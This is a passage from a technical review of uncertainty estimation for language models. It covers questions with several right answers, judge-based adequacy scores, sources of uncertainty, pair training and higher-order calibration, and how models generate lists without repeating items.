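P(C) = Σ p(s), summed over the sampled strings s in C, counting repeats,

and then adds up P(C) over all classes above a threshold τ.

A simpler version of the score uses each class's share of the samples in place of P(C). With a threshold of 0.25, the headache question now gets 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9, the same as the Tylenol question, as it should. But if six right answers each had a share of 1/6, none would pass the threshold and the score would be zero. Without a threshold, every question would score 1. In the tests on Llama-3.1-70B, the simpler version had an AUROC of 0.730 on the mixed questions, lower than plain agreement.

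The version that the researchers recommend uses string probabilities and needs no threshold. Suppose that each answer in the running example has only one wording, with a probability equal to its share. The scores are then

- Tylenol: 18 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.1 = 16.4
- headache: 12 × 0.6 + 6 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.1 = 9.2.

These are not probabilities, but dividing them by 20 gives 0.82 and 0.46, the sums of the squared probabilities. Each sum is the chance that two independent samples are the same string. The recommended score therefore still measures how concentrated the answers are, and still penalizes the headache question for having two right answers.

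The measured gains are modest. On the mixed questions, the method beat every existing method for five of six models, by 0.008 to 0.017 in AUROC. For Llama-3.1-70B, it scored 0.767 on the mixed questions, compared with 0.805 on single-answer questions alone. For the sixth model, Qwen2.5-32B, it scored 0.738, while asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.770. On 500 single-answer questions from another dataset, it scored 0.756 and plain agreement scored 0.780. These results don't establish the state-of-the-art calibration that Wang and colleagues claim, because AUROC measures only ranking and a confidence score of 16.4 can't be compared with an observed frequency.

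The sum also includes wrong answers. If the model had answered the Tylenol question with ibuprofen 18 times at a probability of 0.9, the score would still be 16.4. If it had said acetaminophen 12 times, ibuprofen 6 times and aspirin twice, the score would be 9.2, the same as for the headache question, but only 60% of the answers would be right, compared with 90% for the headache question. Tomov and colleagues' impossibility result has a similar cause, since p alone doesn't show which answers are right.

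Wang and colleagues argue that models give high probabilities to likely correct answers and low ones to spurious answers. They found that over 70% of Llama-3.1-70B's semantic classes had a summed probability below 0.1, and that these were mostly fragments or irrelevant text. That is a good reason to ignore rare answers, but it doesn't show that common ones are right, since the same model got 52% of the single-answer questions wrong when it picked the most likely token at each step.

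### Counting adequate answers

Separating right answers from wrong ones requires some information besides the samples. Ilia and Aziz (2024), in *Variability Need Not Imply Error*, get it from a judge, which can be a person or another language model. The judge decides whether each sampled answer is adequate, meaning acceptable under some plausible reading of the question. The confidence is the share of samples that pass:

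PROBAR = (samples judged adequate) / (all samples).

With a reliable judge, this score is 18/20 = 0.9 for both the Tylenol and the headache question. If the model always answered ibuprofen for Tylenol, the score would fall to zero. Semantic entropy would also be zero, but a semantic entropy of zero would suggest that the answer is reliable.

The researchers tested four versions of OPT, with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters, and drew ten samples per question. One dataset contained questions about a passage, some of them ambiguous. In one story, a mother finds a red book and then a green one, so "What color was her book?" has two good answers. The other tests used 1,070 ambiguous questions from AmbigQA and a next-word prediction task. PROBAR had a higher AUROC than entropy, semantic entropy and asking OPT itself in nearly all cases, including on unambiguous questions. The main exception was OPT-13B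 on AmbigQA. The models' samples on AmbigQA differed mostly in wording, so that dataset was a weak test of the idea.

The automatic judge agreed with a human annotator on about 76% of answers to the passage questions. If it erred at random at this rate, a true share of 0.9 would be measured as about 0.71 and a true share of 0.1 as about 0.29, so their order would stay the same. But a judge is likely to make the same mistake on every copy of an answer, and averaging over samples doesn't remove such errors. Even so, on 50 questions that the researchers labeled by hand, PROBAR with the automatic judge beat semantic entropy with human grouping.

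Two features of the comparison probably favored PROBAR. The judges were Mistral models from 2024 with 12 and 22 billion parameters, and they may have had more knowledge than OPT, a model from 2022. No baseline had the same judge check only the final answer, so the comparison doesn't show how much the sampling contributed. The researchers also divided each semantic entropy by the highest value possible for the number of distinct meanings observed, so ten samples split evenly between two meanings get the same uncertainty score as ten samples with ten different meanings.

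PROBAR also scores the question rather than a single answer. It is the chance that a random answer from the model is adequate, so it is still 0.9 for the headache question when the model gives one of its two wrong answers. Measuring confidence in a particular answer requires the judge's verdict on that answer, preferably as a probability.

Ilia and Aziz suggest using PROBAR together with semantic entropy. When entropy is high, the model can probably give several good answers if PROBAR is also high, but probably lacks the information to answer if PROBAR is low. They leave this combination for future work, but other researchers have since tried to identify why a model's answers vary.

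### Sorting uncertainty by its source

Why a model's answers vary determines what it should do next. If the model lacks knowledge, it should look up the answer or abstain. If the question is unclear, it should ask what the person meant. If several answers are right, it can give one of them.

*Why Don't You Know?* shows that a single score is a poor basis for this choice. Its 539 questions each have a single-answer version, a multi-answer version, and a third version with a key detail removed, such as "When was that building constructed?", for which only a request for clarification counts as correct. The model looks uncertain when several answers are right, because its samples differ, but it often looks certain when the question is unclear, because it settles on one reading. With all three versions mixed, the best of the 16 methods scored 0.426, compared with 0.644 for the best on single-answer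 questions.

Reading the answers is a simple way to look for the source of a model's uncertainty. In *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, Nan, He and colleagues (2025) gave ten answers from one model to another, OpenAI's o1-mini, which labeled the disagreement as ambiguity, a knowledge gap or both. When asked who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, a model sometimes named Robert Borden and sometimes Arthur Meighen, and the answers mentioned that Meighen replaced Borden in July. Since the answers contained the relevant facts, the disagreement came from the ambiguity of the question.

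To check the labels, the researchers clarified the questions and sampled answers again. Uncertainty fell sharply for questions labeled ambiguous and hardly changed for those labeled as knowledge gaps. This is reasonable evidence for the labels, but the method examines only questions with high entropy, so it misses confident mistakes and unclear questions that the model always interprets the same way. It also has no label for a clear question with several right answers, such as the request for a headache drug.

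Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, do make room for that case. They start from the fact that a question may leave open what the person wants, which they call the intent, z. If p\*_z is the true answer distribution once the intent is known, and p\* is its average over the possible intents, then

CE(p\*, p) = average of H(p\*_z) + average of KL(p\*_z‖p\*) + KL(p\*‖p).

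The last term is the epistemic uncertainty in Tomov and colleagues' formula, and the first two add up to the aleatoric uncertainty, H(p\*). Clarification would remove the middle term, which Vashurin and colleagues call specification uncertainty, and leave the first term as the remaining aleatoric uncertainty.

Suppose someone asks "Who won the race?" and could mean either of two races with different winners. The true distribution over answers is an even split, with an entropy of 0.69 nats. All of that entropy is specification uncertainty, so it is worth asking which race they mean. An even split between two headache drugs has the same entropy, but if the person has no particular drug in mind, asking which one they mean doesn't reduce it.

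In practice, a program generates possible clarifications and compares the model's answers to them. Bairu Hou and colleagues introduced this technique in 2023, and Vashurin and colleagues add an estimate of the epistemic term. They tested how well each term identifies underspecified questions, using two small Gemma models and a mixed set of models:

| Score | AUROC, 1,000 questions and damaged copies | AUROC, AmbigQA |
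|---|---|---|
| Specification uncertainty | 0.77 to 0.79 | 0.60 to 0.67 |
| Remaining aleatoric uncertainty | 0.54 to 0.58 | 0.51 to 0.54 |
| Epistemic uncertainty | 0.52 to 0.53 | 0.44 to 0.55 |
| Total entropy without clarifications | 0.73 to 0.78 | 0.49 to 0.50 |

On the damaged questions, ordinary entropy did nearly as well without the extra work. The gain on AmbigQA is larger, but a system with an AUROC of 0.67 would still make many needless requests for clarification.

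Of the three terms, the remaining aleatoric uncertainty was the best at detecting wrong answers to questions like those the models were trained on. This is odd, because better knowledge supposedly can't reduce aleatoric uncertainty, but the researchers have to estimate it from the spread in the models' own answers, whatever causes that spread.

*From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) objects to measuring ambiguity through answers at all. If a question about who won could refer to two races, a model that knows nothing about either may name the same wrong winner for both, which hides the ambiguity, or guess at random, which exaggerates it. The paper recommends measuring the spread of possible interpretations directly, which also saves computation because a system that is going to ask for clarification doesn't need to answer first.

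*The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) divides uncertainty into three parts, which come from the question's phrasing, gaps in the model's knowledge and randomness in generating text. It measures the first with paraphrases of the question and the second with an ensemble. The parts are not independent, since an ambiguous question can also make the generated text more variable. The paper has no separate category for uncertainty that arises because several answers are right, which would probably be counted mostly as randomness in generation.

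*COMET* (Chun, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which studies models that answer questions about images, comes closest to using inclusion probabilities. A model estimates the probability that each candidate answer is valid for the image and question, and these probabilities need not sum to one. *COMET* then rescales them to sum to one and computes a type of entropy, −log Σ π², where π is a candidate's rescaled probability. It splits the result into one part for how many answers the question allows and another for how many remain plausible given the image. The paper reports that the score identified likely errors better than existing methods.

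Rescaling the inclusion probabilities to sum to 1 discards much of their information. If four candidates have inclusion probabilities of 0.95 each, any choice is almost certainly right, whereas at 0.05 each, any choice is almost certainly wrong. In both cases, rescaling gives every candidate a probability of 0.25 and an uncertainty of log 4 overall.

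## What a second answer reveals about the model's knowledge

No score computed from a model's answer distribution alone can show how close that distribution is to the true one. A prediction for two answers to the same question contains more information. Suppose that one coin is fair, and that another comes from a box in which half the coins have two heads and half have two tails. For either coin, the best prediction for one flip is a 0.5 probability of heads. For two flips of the same coin, the best predictions differ:

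| Two flips | Fair coin | Coin from the box |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Heads, tails | 0.25 | 0 |
| Tails, heads | 0.25 | 0 |
| Tails, tails | 0.25 | 0.5 |

A marginal prediction covers one outcome, and a joint prediction covers several outcomes together. The joint prediction shows how much an observer would learn from one flip. After one head, the probability of a second head stays at 0.5 for the fair coin but rises to 1 for the coin from the box, whose uncertainty is epistemic.

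A model might be asked to name a drug for a headache and the active ingredient of a brand it doesn't recognize, and give ibuprofen and acetaminophen a probability of 0.5 each on both questions. If a pharmacist then answers "ibuprofen" to both, the model should keep its prediction of a second pharmacist's answer near 0.5 for the headache, because the second pharmacist may well prefer acetaminophen. For the brand, it should raise the probability that the second pharmacist also says ibuprofen to nearly 1.

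### The earlier case for joint predictions

Wen, Osband and colleagues showed in *From Predictions to Decisions* (2021) that many decisions require accurate joint predictions. With the two coins, for example, someone who wants as many heads as possible in ten flips, and can choose either coin each time, should start with the coin from the box. If it lands heads, they should keep flipping it; otherwise, they should switch to the fair coin. This gives 7.25 heads on average, compared with 5 from the fair coin alone. Marginal predictions can't lead to this strategy because they are the same for both coins.

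Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) used this example to introduce a benchmark in *The Neural Testbed*. They generated random two-class problems with known probabilities, trained seven kinds of model on them, and measured the KL divergence from the true probabilities to each model's predictions. The models scored nearly the same when predicting one label at a time (0.122 to 0.130), but ranged from 0.947 to 1.375 when predicting ten labels together. On ten labels, an ordinary ensemble scored 1.356, barely better than a single network's 1.367. Adding a fixed random function to each member of the ensemble reduced its score to 1.015. In a separate decision task, models with better joint predictions performed better, while the quality of marginal predictions made no significant difference.

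The same team proposed a general design for such models in *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021). The network receives a random number z, called the epistemic index, along with the question. Its joint prediction is an average over z:

P(y₁, y₂) = average over z of P(y₁ | z) × P(y₂ | z).

If z determines whether the network predicts heads with certainty or tails with certainty, the result matches the table's column for the coin from the box. If the output doesn't depend on z, the result matches the column for the fair coin. An ensemble is a special case in which z selects the member. An epinet, which requires less computation, is a small network that adds this dependence on z to an existing model. On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, a network with an epinet made better joint predictions than an ensemble of 100 networks, while using less computation than two networks.

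Joint predictions are harder to test on real data because the labels of two randomly chosen inputs are usually only weakly related. *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* (2022) therefore picks two inputs at random and samples repeatedly from that pair, so each is likely to appear several times. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) uses this technique to test predictions of preferences.

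In these methods, how much a network's predictions vary with z depends on its design and training, but training on one label per input gives no direct evidence of whether they vary by the right amount.

### Training on pairs

In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) measure what a model doesn't know by collecting two answers to each question. They compare the model to a student who peeks at someone else's answer. A student who already knows the material gains nothing by peeking, so the amount the model gains from seeing one of the answers measures how much it doesn't know.

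The method has three steps:

1. Collect two independent answers, y₁ and y₂, to each question x, for example from two experts who don't consult each other.
2. Train the model to predict y₁ from the question, and y₂ from the question together with y₁. The loss is the usual logarithmic penalty on both predictions.
3. To evaluate an answer y to a new question, compute its probability twice, first as y₁ and then as y₂ with y itself in the place of y₁.

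The third step does not require an expert. The model has learned to treat whatever answer comes first as true, so the rise in probability, which Johnson and colleagues call "cheating", shows how much the model would have learned from a true answer.

Calibration explains why the measure works. A model gives the same prediction for every question in a group that it can't tell apart. If the model is calibrated, p(y) is the average of the true probability p\*(y) over this group. But p\*(y) may vary a lot within the group. For the coins in the box, it is 1 for half the coins and 0 for the rest. A model is second-order calibrated if it also predicts this variation correctly, giving the right variance for each answer's true probability and the right covariance for each pair of answers.

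Johnson and colleagues prove that second-order calibration is equivalent to ordinary calibration on pairs. Each calibrated model of pairs corresponds to exactly one second-order calibrated model, and the reverse. The variance part of the proof is short. Two independent answers to one question are both y with probability p\*(y)², so a calibrated model of pairs assigns this outcome the average of p\*(y)² over the group. Subtracting the square of the average p\*(y) leaves the variance:

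V(y|x) = p(y|x) × [p(y|y,x) − p(y|x)],

where p(y|y,x) is the probability of y as the second answer when y was also the first.

For the fair coin, V is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0. For the coin from the box, it is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25. The square root of 0.25 is 0.5, which is the distance between the prediction of 0.5 and the true probability of heads for every coin in the box. If the box instead held coins that land heads 90% or 10% of the time, V would be 0.16 and the distance would be 0.4.

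V also gives a confidence interval for the true probability, which differs from the prediction by more than √(V/β) in at most a fraction β of cases. For example, if a calibrated model predicts heads with probability 0.5 and V is 0.0005, setting β to 0.05 shows that at least 95% of such coins must have a true probability of heads between 0.4 and 0.6.

### Why the second answer must be independent

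A second answer makes it possible to estimate the error in a prediction, as two flips of the same coin show. Let y₁ and y₂ be 1 for heads and 0 for tails, let p be the predicted probability of heads, and let p\* be the true probability. Because the flips are independent, the average of (y₁ − p)(y₂ − p) is (p\* − p)², the squared error in the prediction. If p = 0.5, the product is always 0.25 for a two-headed coin. For a fair coin, it is 0.25 or −0.25 equally often, so it averages to zero.

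Using the same flip twice would give an average of (p\* − p)² + p\*(1 − p\*), which is 0.25 for both coins. In *Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?*, Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues (2025) prove the corresponding result for models that predict numbers, such as wind-tunnel measurements. The covariance between the two predicted answers measures epistemic uncertainty when the answers in each pair are independent, but only total uncertainty when the second answer is a copy of the first.

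For two-class problems, Johnson and colleagues use this calculation to correct a model that isn't well calibrated. They compare its estimated variances with a separate set of paired answers and widen the confidence intervals as needed. The corrected intervals are valid whatever the true distribution is. With only single answers, nobody can guarantee useful intervals of this kind without further assumptions.

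### Confidence when several answers are right

With many possible answers, users may care less about the exact value of p\*(y) than about whether it is zero. Johnson and colleagues call an answer with p\*(y) = 0 a statistical hallucination, and measure confidence with a ratio:

C(y|x) = p(y|x) / p(y|y,x).

For a calibrated model, C is between 0 and 1, and it equals 1 only if p(y|x) is exactly right. The chance that y is a statistical hallucination is at most 1 − C. For the answer "heads", C is 1 for the fair coin and 0.5 for the coin from the box, where heads is impossible half the time.

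Unlike the share of agreeing samples, this ratio doesn't fall just because a question has several right answers. If a model has learned six equally common answers and gives each a probability of 1/6, seeing one of them leaves that answer's probability at 1/6, so C is 1. If an answer counts as right whenever p\* gives it a nonzero probability, C is a lower bound on the inclusion probability.

The bound can be loose. Suppose that 20% of experts name ibuprofen for one kind of pain and 80% for another, and the model can't distinguish the two questions. It then gives ibuprofen a probability of 0.5, and C is only 0.74 even though ibuprofen is never a statistical hallucination. The method also counts a common mistake as a valid answer if some experts repeat it, because p\* then gives that mistake a positive probability.

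A program can use C to decide whether to answer. If the model is calibrated and the program withholds every answer with 1 − C above 0.05, at most 5% of the answers it gives will be statistical hallucinations.

### Tests on images, sentences and routes

Johnson and colleagues first tested pair training on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs. At least 50 people assigned each photograph to one of ten classes, and the models had to predict the share of people who chose each class. Pair training used two people's labels for the same image together, while the other methods used them as separate examples. The table compares each method's estimate of its squared error with its actual squared error, both summed over the ten classes. In the harder version, the researchers added classes and scrambled the middle of each image.

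| Method | Reported | Actual | Reported, harder version | Actual, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Epinet | 0.015 | 0.071 | 0.087 | 0.163 |
| Pair training, ordinary network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pair training, SNGP (a network designed for better uncertainty estimates) | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's estimated error was the same on both versions, although its actual error nearly tripled. The estimates from pair training with SNGP were almost exactly right on both. Errors could cancel out in these averages, but a calibration error computed over 100 bins gave the same result. For pair training with SNGP, it was 0.009 on the original images and 0.011 on the harder ones, while for the ensemble it rose from 0.039 to 0.134. Pair training didn't make the predictions themselves worse. On the original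 images, all four methods were between 93.4% and 94.9% accurate.

In the second test, the researchers trained a small language model, with 19 million parameters, to respond to requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of π" with a random true statement about the digit. A response might name the digit, spell it or say whether it is even, so every request had many right answers. Early digits appeared more often in training, and the model never learned many of the later ones.

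For digit 2,506, the model gave "That's spelled S E V E N" a probability of 0.0022, which rose to 0.024 when the same sentence was already there as the first answer. The ratio of the first probability to the second, C, is 0.094, close to the one-in-ten chance that an unknown digit is seven. For "Sure, that's six", C was 0.25, which is probably too high. Across 120 sampled statements for each of the first 3,000 digits, the share of false statements was usually slightly below 1 − C, as the theory predicts. Filtering by C also let the model give more answers with fewer false ones than filtering by probability or by the size of semantic clusters.

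C sometimes exceeded 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model. In rare cases it was above 10,000, mostly when the first answer was garbled. The researchers therefore recommend rejecting answers with C far above or below 1.

In the third test, a model with 85 million parameters learned to cross a simulated frozen lake by imitating experts. The experts always knew which patch of ice was unsafe, but the model could see the patch only half the time. Plain imitation would lead the model to cross at random when it couldn't see the patch. When the researchers rejected routes whose C differed from 1 by more than 0.05, the model crossed if the patch was visible and otherwise took the safe way around.

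### More than two answers

Pairs of answers determine the mean and variance of the true probabilities within a group, but groups with the same mean and variance can still differ. Suppose one box holds equal numbers of coins that land heads 90% and 10% of the time. In another, 32% of the coins have two heads, 32% have two tails and 36% are fair. The probability of heads has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.16 in both boxes, so you can't tell them apart by flipping each coin twice or, in this case, even three times. You can with four flips per coin, since the probability of four heads is 0.328 for the first box and 0.343 for the second.

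*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to any number of answers. A k-snapshot is a set of k independent answers to one question. The paper's models predict a mixture of distributions over answers rather than a single distribution. An example is "half the coins always land heads and half never do". A model is higher-order calibrated if this mixture matches the true distributions in each group of inputs that the model treats alike. In kth-order calibration, the mixture only has to match the observed k-snapshots. Ordinary calibration is the case k = 1, and pair training is meant to achieve the case k = 2.

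Higher-order calibration makes it possible to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. It guarantees that the model's estimate of aleatoric uncertainty equals the true aleatoric uncertainty averaged over each group of questions the model doesn't distinguish between. The estimate may still be wrong for individual questions in the group.

The number of answers needed per question, k, depends on how one measures uncertainty. Two answers are enough for the measure 4q(1 − q), where q is the true probability of heads, because its average depends only on the mean and variance of q. That average is 0.36 for both boxes of coins. Entropy requires more answers because its average differs between the boxes, at 0.47 bits for the box of biased coins and 0.36 bits for the mixed box. Ahdritz and colleagues prove that the gap between kth-order and full higher-order calibration is at most the number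 of classes divided by 2√k. Halving this bound takes four times as many answers per question.

The number of questions required also grows with k, the number of answers per question. The simplest method divides the inputs into groups and records how often each possible snapshot occurs in each group. With m classes, there can be up to mᵏ kinds of snapshot, and more kinds require more data for the same guaranteed accuracy. Ignoring the order of the answers reduces the number of kinds. For ten classes, it falls from 100 to 55 for pairs and from 100,000 to 2,002 for 5-snapshots. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence still requires about 8,200 pairs or 278,000 5-snapshots in every group. With two classes, there are only k + 1 kinds when order is ignored, so the data requirement grows slowly.

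These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, and the method worked with much less data in practice. Ahdritz and colleagues applied it to an existing image classifier, using half of CIFAR-10H to calibrate 100 groups of images. The estimates of aleatoric uncertainty improved as k increased, and going beyond k = 2 helped significantly. But open-ended questions have no fixed list of classes to count. A language model trained on pairs can generalize across different wordings and questions, but its calibration is then not guaranteed.

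### Repairing existing estimates

Paired answers can also correct a model's uncertainty estimates without retraining it. In *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*, Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026) start with a two-class model, such as an ensemble, that outputs a probability and a variance. They add a little noise to both numbers and use paired labels to learn how the numbers relate to the true mean and variance. The error in the measured calibration shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of pairs, which is nearly the best possible rate. In a simulation with 20 deliberately undertrained networks and 20,000 pairs, the correlation between estimated and true variance rose from 0.10 to 0.74, and the calibration error fell from 0.37 to 0.04.

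The researchers also tested the correction on 300 weather-related items, each labeled by 20 people. The task was to find the items on which two new people would disagree. Using the corrected variances, they found 46.4 disagreements per 100 items selected, compared with 30.9 when only the mean was corrected and 49.8 with perfect knowledge. This test favored the method because the researchers constructed the scores so that neither the probability nor the variance was informative on its own.

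*Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026) proposes a criterion called epistemic calibration that needs only one label per input. Among all inputs with the same predicted mixture, the observed frequency must match the mixture's mean. A model can meet this criterion even if its variance is entirely wrong. For example, a model that describes every fair coin as "either two-headed or two-tailed", with a mixture mean of 0.5, passes because the coins land heads half the time. Flipping each coin twice would expose the mistake as soon as one coin landed heads once and tails once.

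### Language models and lists

The main obstacle to using these methods is getting several independent answers to the same question. Some events happen only once, such as the outcome of one patient's treatment. Forum threads contain several answers, but later writers have usually read the earlier ones, so the answers aren't independent. Surveys and repeated labeling do provide independent answers, at extra cost. Ahdritz and colleagues also suggest sampling answers from a large model when training a smaller one to imitate it. This makes k-snapshots easy to collect, but p\* is then the larger model's distribution, including its mistakes.

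A program could also generate pairs from a complete list of right answers by drawing two at random, allowing the same answer twice. This defines p\* as uniform over the right answers, which avoids the dispute over corpus frequencies and suits a user who will accept any right answer.

Training on sequences of answers suits language models because they already predict each piece of text from what came before. In *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts*, Ye and Namkoong (2024) show that a model trained on observations whose order doesn't matter can express epistemic uncertainty through the variation in its predictions of future observations. In *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language*, Wang, Zollo and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to people by training a language model on many students' test answers, with each student's answers in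 random order. They then use the model to choose the questions that should reveal most about a new student. Because each student answers different questions, this measures uncertainty about the student, not about the answer to any one question.

Ordinary language models have had no such training, so the formulas for V and C don't apply to them. If a prompt contains an earlier answer, an ordinary model may repeat it, dispute it or avoid it for reasons unrelated to the model's knowledge. This may be why iterative prompting, which adds an earlier answer to the prompt, did little better than semantic entropy on questions with several right answers in Tomov and colleagues' tests.

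A list of distinct answers produced by joint generation can't replace independent answers either. Suppose a model asked to list the components of the fire triangle is equally likely to start with heat, fuel or oxygen. Once it has written "heat", the probability of "heat" as the next item falls to about zero. V would be 1/3 × (0 − 1/3) = −0.11, but a variance can't be negative, and computing C would require dividing by zero. The probability of "fuel" rises from 1/3 to 1/2 because one alternative is gone, even if the model could already list all three components at the start.

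## How a model generates several answers in one response

Because each answer in a list can depend on the ones before it, the probability of the list is a product of conditional probabilities. For a question x and answers a₁ to aₙ,

P(a₁, …, aₙ, stop | x) = P(a₁ | x) × P(a₂ | x, a₁) × … × P(aₙ | x, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁) × P(stop | x, a₁, …, aₙ).

If an answer has several tokens, its factor is the product of their probabilities. The last factor is the probability that the model ends the list after these answers. Without it, the formula would give the total probability of all lists that begin with these answers.

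Most questions don't ask for a particular order, so usually only the set of answers matters. The probability of a set is the sum of the probabilities of all its orderings. Suppose a model is listing the components of the fire triangle. It is equally likely to start with heat, fuel or oxygen, and equally likely to continue with either of the other two. It then adds the third component with probability 0.9 and stops too early with probability 0.1. Each full ordering has a probability of 1/3 × 1/2 × 0.9 = 0.15. There are six orderings, so the full set has a probability of 0.9. Using only the probability of the list the model wrote would make the model seem far less certain than it is.

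### Drawing without repeats

The simplest idealization of a list is a series of draws from the answer distribution p in which no answer can come up twice. Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2020), in *Estimating Gradients for Discrete Random Variables by Sampling without Replacement*, use such draws to avoid wasting computation on duplicate samples. After each draw, one removes the answer and divides the remaining probabilities by their total, so a list of k answers has the probability

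P(a₁, …, a_k) = p(a₁) × p(a₂) / [1 − p(a₁)] × … × p(a_k) / [1 − p(a₁) − … − p(a_k₋₁)].

On the headache question, let ibuprofen have a probability of 0.6, acetaminophen 0.3 and an antibiotic, which is wrong, 0.1. Once the model has listed ibuprofen, only 0.4 of the probability remains, and acetaminophen rises from 0.3 to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. These are the possible sets of two:

| Set | In this order | In reverse order | Total |
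|---|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen, acetaminophen | 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.450 | 0.3 × 0.857 = 0.257 | 0.707 |
| Ibuprofen, antibiotic | 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.150 | 0.1 × 0.667 = 0.067 | 0.217 |
| Acetaminophen, antibiotic | 0.3 × 0.143 = 0.043 | 0.1 × 0.333 = 0.033 | 0.076 |

The set of the two right drugs thus has a probability of about 0.71. Sampling repeatedly until two different answers appeared would give the same result.

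A later item's token probability is the chance that the model names it next, not the chance that it is right, so the 0.75 is not a confidence. If the same probabilities belonged to a single-answer question and were well calibrated, the second answer would have a 0.3 chance of being right, and 0.75 would be its chance of being right if the first answer was wrong. On the headache question, acetaminophen works whether or not ibuprofen does, so its inclusion probability might be 0.95 both before and after the model writes "ibuprofen". If the model had to list three items from these candidates, the antibiotic would have a probability of 1 once the other two were on the list, although it does nothing for a headache.

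The chance of appearing anywhere in the list isn't a confidence either. In lists of two, ibuprofen appears with probability 0.92, acetaminophen with 0.78 and the antibiotic with 0.29. These figures add up to 2 because the list has two places, regardless of how many candidates are right. (Kool and colleagues use "inclusion probability" for a closely related quantity, the chance that an item is in the sample.)

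The number of possible orderings grows quickly, from two for two answers to 3,628,800 for ten. Kool and colleagues show how to compute the probability of a set efficiently in the idealized case, where the original probabilities determine every factor. This shortcut doesn't work for a language model, because each factor can depend on the exact order of the earlier items. Sampling many lists and counting how often each set appears gives an estimate instead.

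### When the list stops

The draws above have a fixed length. *Learning Unmasking Policies for Diffusion Language Models* (2025) describes a variable-length version for models that fill in several positions of a text at once. The program draws positions without repeats, and after the first one, it can also draw "stop", which has its own weight.

The same scheme works for answers. Suppose stopping has a weight of 0.2 in the headache example. After the model lists ibuprofen, the remaining weights are 0.3 for acetaminophen, 0.1 for the antibiotic and 0.2 for stopping. Acetaminophen now has a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.75, and stopping has 0.33. After the model lists both drugs, stopping has 0.67. Acetaminophen is as good a drug as before, but its probability is lower because the model can now end the list instead.

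A language model's probability of stopping can depend on anything in the text so far. A model asked for three cities will normally stop after three, even if it could name more. If the request is for every right answer, the probability of stopping could in principle reflect how likely the list is to be complete. But lists in ordinary text often end because the writer wanted only a few examples, so training on such text does not strongly push the probability to match that likelihood.

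Another option is to state the number of answers first. Madaan, Rajagopal and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional set generation using Seq2seq models*, trained models to write the size of the set before its members, for example "3" before "heat, fuel, oxygen". The product then starts with P(n | x), the probability of the size, which is available before the model generates any answers. Combined with a method for choosing informative orders of the training answers, this gave an average relative improvement of 20% across four datasets, with models up to the size of GPT-3. The risk is that a model may write "6" when it can produce only four correct answers, and must then either add two incorrect ones or list fewer than six.

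Any model that keeps generating after its knowledge runs out can pad its response with invented or repeated facts. *From Loops to Oops* (Ivgi et al., 2024) found that as uncertainty grows, models shift from inventing facts to repeating earlier ones in different words, and finally to repeating them verbatim. In the Pythia family of research models, larger models produced more correct facts but also more invented ones, and repeated themselves less. Repetition is easy to notice, so padding in a larger model's list may be harder to spot.

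### How a model avoids repeating itself

To list several answers without repeating any, a model must recall the right answers and rule out the ones it has already given. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (Yan and Jia, 2025) traces how two small models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, do both. The prompts asked for three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three movies with an actor.

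Both models have 32 layers, and each layer has two main parts. Attention brings information from earlier tokens to the current position, and a feed-forward network then processes it. Yan and Jia converted the output of each part into scores for possible next tokens, which are positive for tokens the part promotes and negative for tokens it suppresses.

On average over lists such as Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, the feed-forward networks promoted all three answers at every step. In the last few layers, attention to the earlier answers suppressed those answers, and the feed-forward networks strengthened this suppression. The model therefore recalls the full group of answers each time and then removes the ones it has already given.

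Two kinds of intervention support this account. In the first, the researchers added noise to the subject (such as the country) or to the earlier answers, and measured how much the activity of individual components affected the prediction. The effect on the probability of the next answer peaked at about 0.55 in both cases, so the prediction depends heavily on both. In the second, they compared the feed-forward outputs when the last token could attend to the earlier answers and when it could not. Access to the earlier answers made the feed-forward networks suppress those answers and promote new ones.

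The idealized draws lack this second effect, so listing Beijing raises Shanghai's probability only by removing a competitor. "Beijing" can also help a real model recall Shanghai, so dividing the first step's probabilities by the probability left after removing Beijing won't give the second step's exactly. The researchers found that attention heads (the separate units within attention) that promoted answers more often also tended to suppress them more often, so recall and suppression may not be independent processes. The analysis covers only lists in which every item was right, so it doesn't explain how wrong items get onto a list.

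The output probabilities show the same pattern. In an example from *MAQA*, a Mistral model listed countries on the Mediterranean coast. Its most likely first tokens were Italy, Spain, France and Greece. After it wrote "Italy", the most likely next tokens were France, Spain and Greece. After it then wrote "France", they were Spain and Greece.

Whether models suppress repetition depends on the context. *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) tested 12 language models on sentences whose context called for repeating an earlier item, and on control sentences whose context didn't. The models generally repeated the item in the first case and not in the second. But a very small model with 70 million parameters tended to copy the latest noun even in the controls, as in "France or Spain or Germany or Germany".

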